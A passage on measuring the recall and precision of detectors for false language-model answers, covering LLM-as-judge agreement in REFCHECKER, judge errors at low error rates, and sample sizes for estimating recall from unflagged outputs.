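Word overlap is more lenient than exact matching, but it can also mislead. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that labels based on overlap made detectors of false answers look too good. Their scores fell steeply when a language model validated against human judgements labelled the answers instead. Answer length alone sometimes did as well as a complex detector, so it is a useful baseline.

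*REFCHECKER* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to score models that turn an answer into triples. The same fact can become a triple in many ways, and a language model can recognise paraphrases. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each triple was faithful to the answer, which gave precision, and supplied the missing triples, which gave recall. Language models also make mistakes, but people who evaluated 30 samples agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 93.7% of the time on precision and 91.9% on recall.

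| Extractor | F1 according to GPT-4 Turbo | F1 according to people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| Claude 2 | 93.0% | 95.7% |
| Mixtral | 85.5% | 85.4% |

Mixtral was well behind in both evaluations, but the best extractor differed between them. GPT-4 Turbo may have favoured a closely related model, though 30 samples are too few to tell. In another test, scored only by GPT-4 Turbo, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had an F1 of 86.4% and Claude 2 had 87.0%. That 0.6-point gap is much smaller than the 2.7-point difference between GPT-4 Turbo's and the human evaluators' scores for Claude 2.

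A judge's mistakes distort test results more when real errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are wrong, and the judge recognises all 20 but also marks 3% of the correct items as wrong. The judge then labels about 49 items as wrong. A perfect detector would flag only the 20 real errors, so its measured recall would be about 40%. People could correct this by rechecking the 49 items, but they would also need to check a sample of the items the judge accepted, in case it missed some errors.

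### Estimating recall from unflagged outputs

If people read only the flagged outputs, recall stays unknown, as it did for OmitEHR. Estimating it also requires reading a random sample of the unflagged outputs.

The simplest design is a random sample of all outputs. For a recall of r and a margin of error of m, the number of real errors the sample needs at 95% confidence is about

1.96² × r(1 − r) / m²

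Estimating a recall near 80% to within 10 points at 95% confidence requires 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62 errors. If 2% of outputs contain an error, a team has to read about 3,100 outputs to find that many.

| Error rate | Outputs to read for a margin of 10 points | Outputs to read for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 620 | 2,460 |
| 5% | 1,240 | 4,920 |
| 2% | 3,100 | 12,300 |
| 1% | 6,200 | 24,600 |

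The margin of error on a detector's recall depends on how many errors the test sample contains, not on its total size. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises sellers of legal search software for implying that a random sample of 385 documents measures recall to within five points. If 2% of a generator's outputs were wrong, a sample of 385 would contain about eight errors, and the margin on recall would be roughly 28 points.

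A team can also sample the flagged and unflagged outputs separately. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the estimate as

recall = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀)

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of each sample that are wrong.

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 outputs are wrong, and the detector catches 1,600 of them and raises 4,900 false alarms. The 93,500 unflagged outputs contain the other 400 errors, or about one in 234. A sample of 300 unflagged outputs has a 28% chance of containing no errors, in which case the estimated recall would be 100%. Webber warns about this problem and shows that small samples can also overestimate recall on average. In one example, true recall was 25% but the average estimate was 31%.

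If reviewers have already checked every flag, reading about 2,300 unflagged outputs gives a margin of roughly 10 points on recall. That saves only about a quarter of the reading, because most of the uncertainty comes from the missed errors. The sample would contain about ten missed errors, too few for the usual symmetrical interval to be accurate. With exactly ten, a more exact calculation would put recall between 68% and 89%. For such cases, Webber recommends a Bayesian method that estimates the number of errors in flagged and unflagged outputs separately and allows lopsided intervals.

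Dividing the unflagged outputs into groups by detector score can make the estimate more precise. The team can then read more of the outputs that scored just below the threshold, where missed errors are probably most common, and weight each group by its size.
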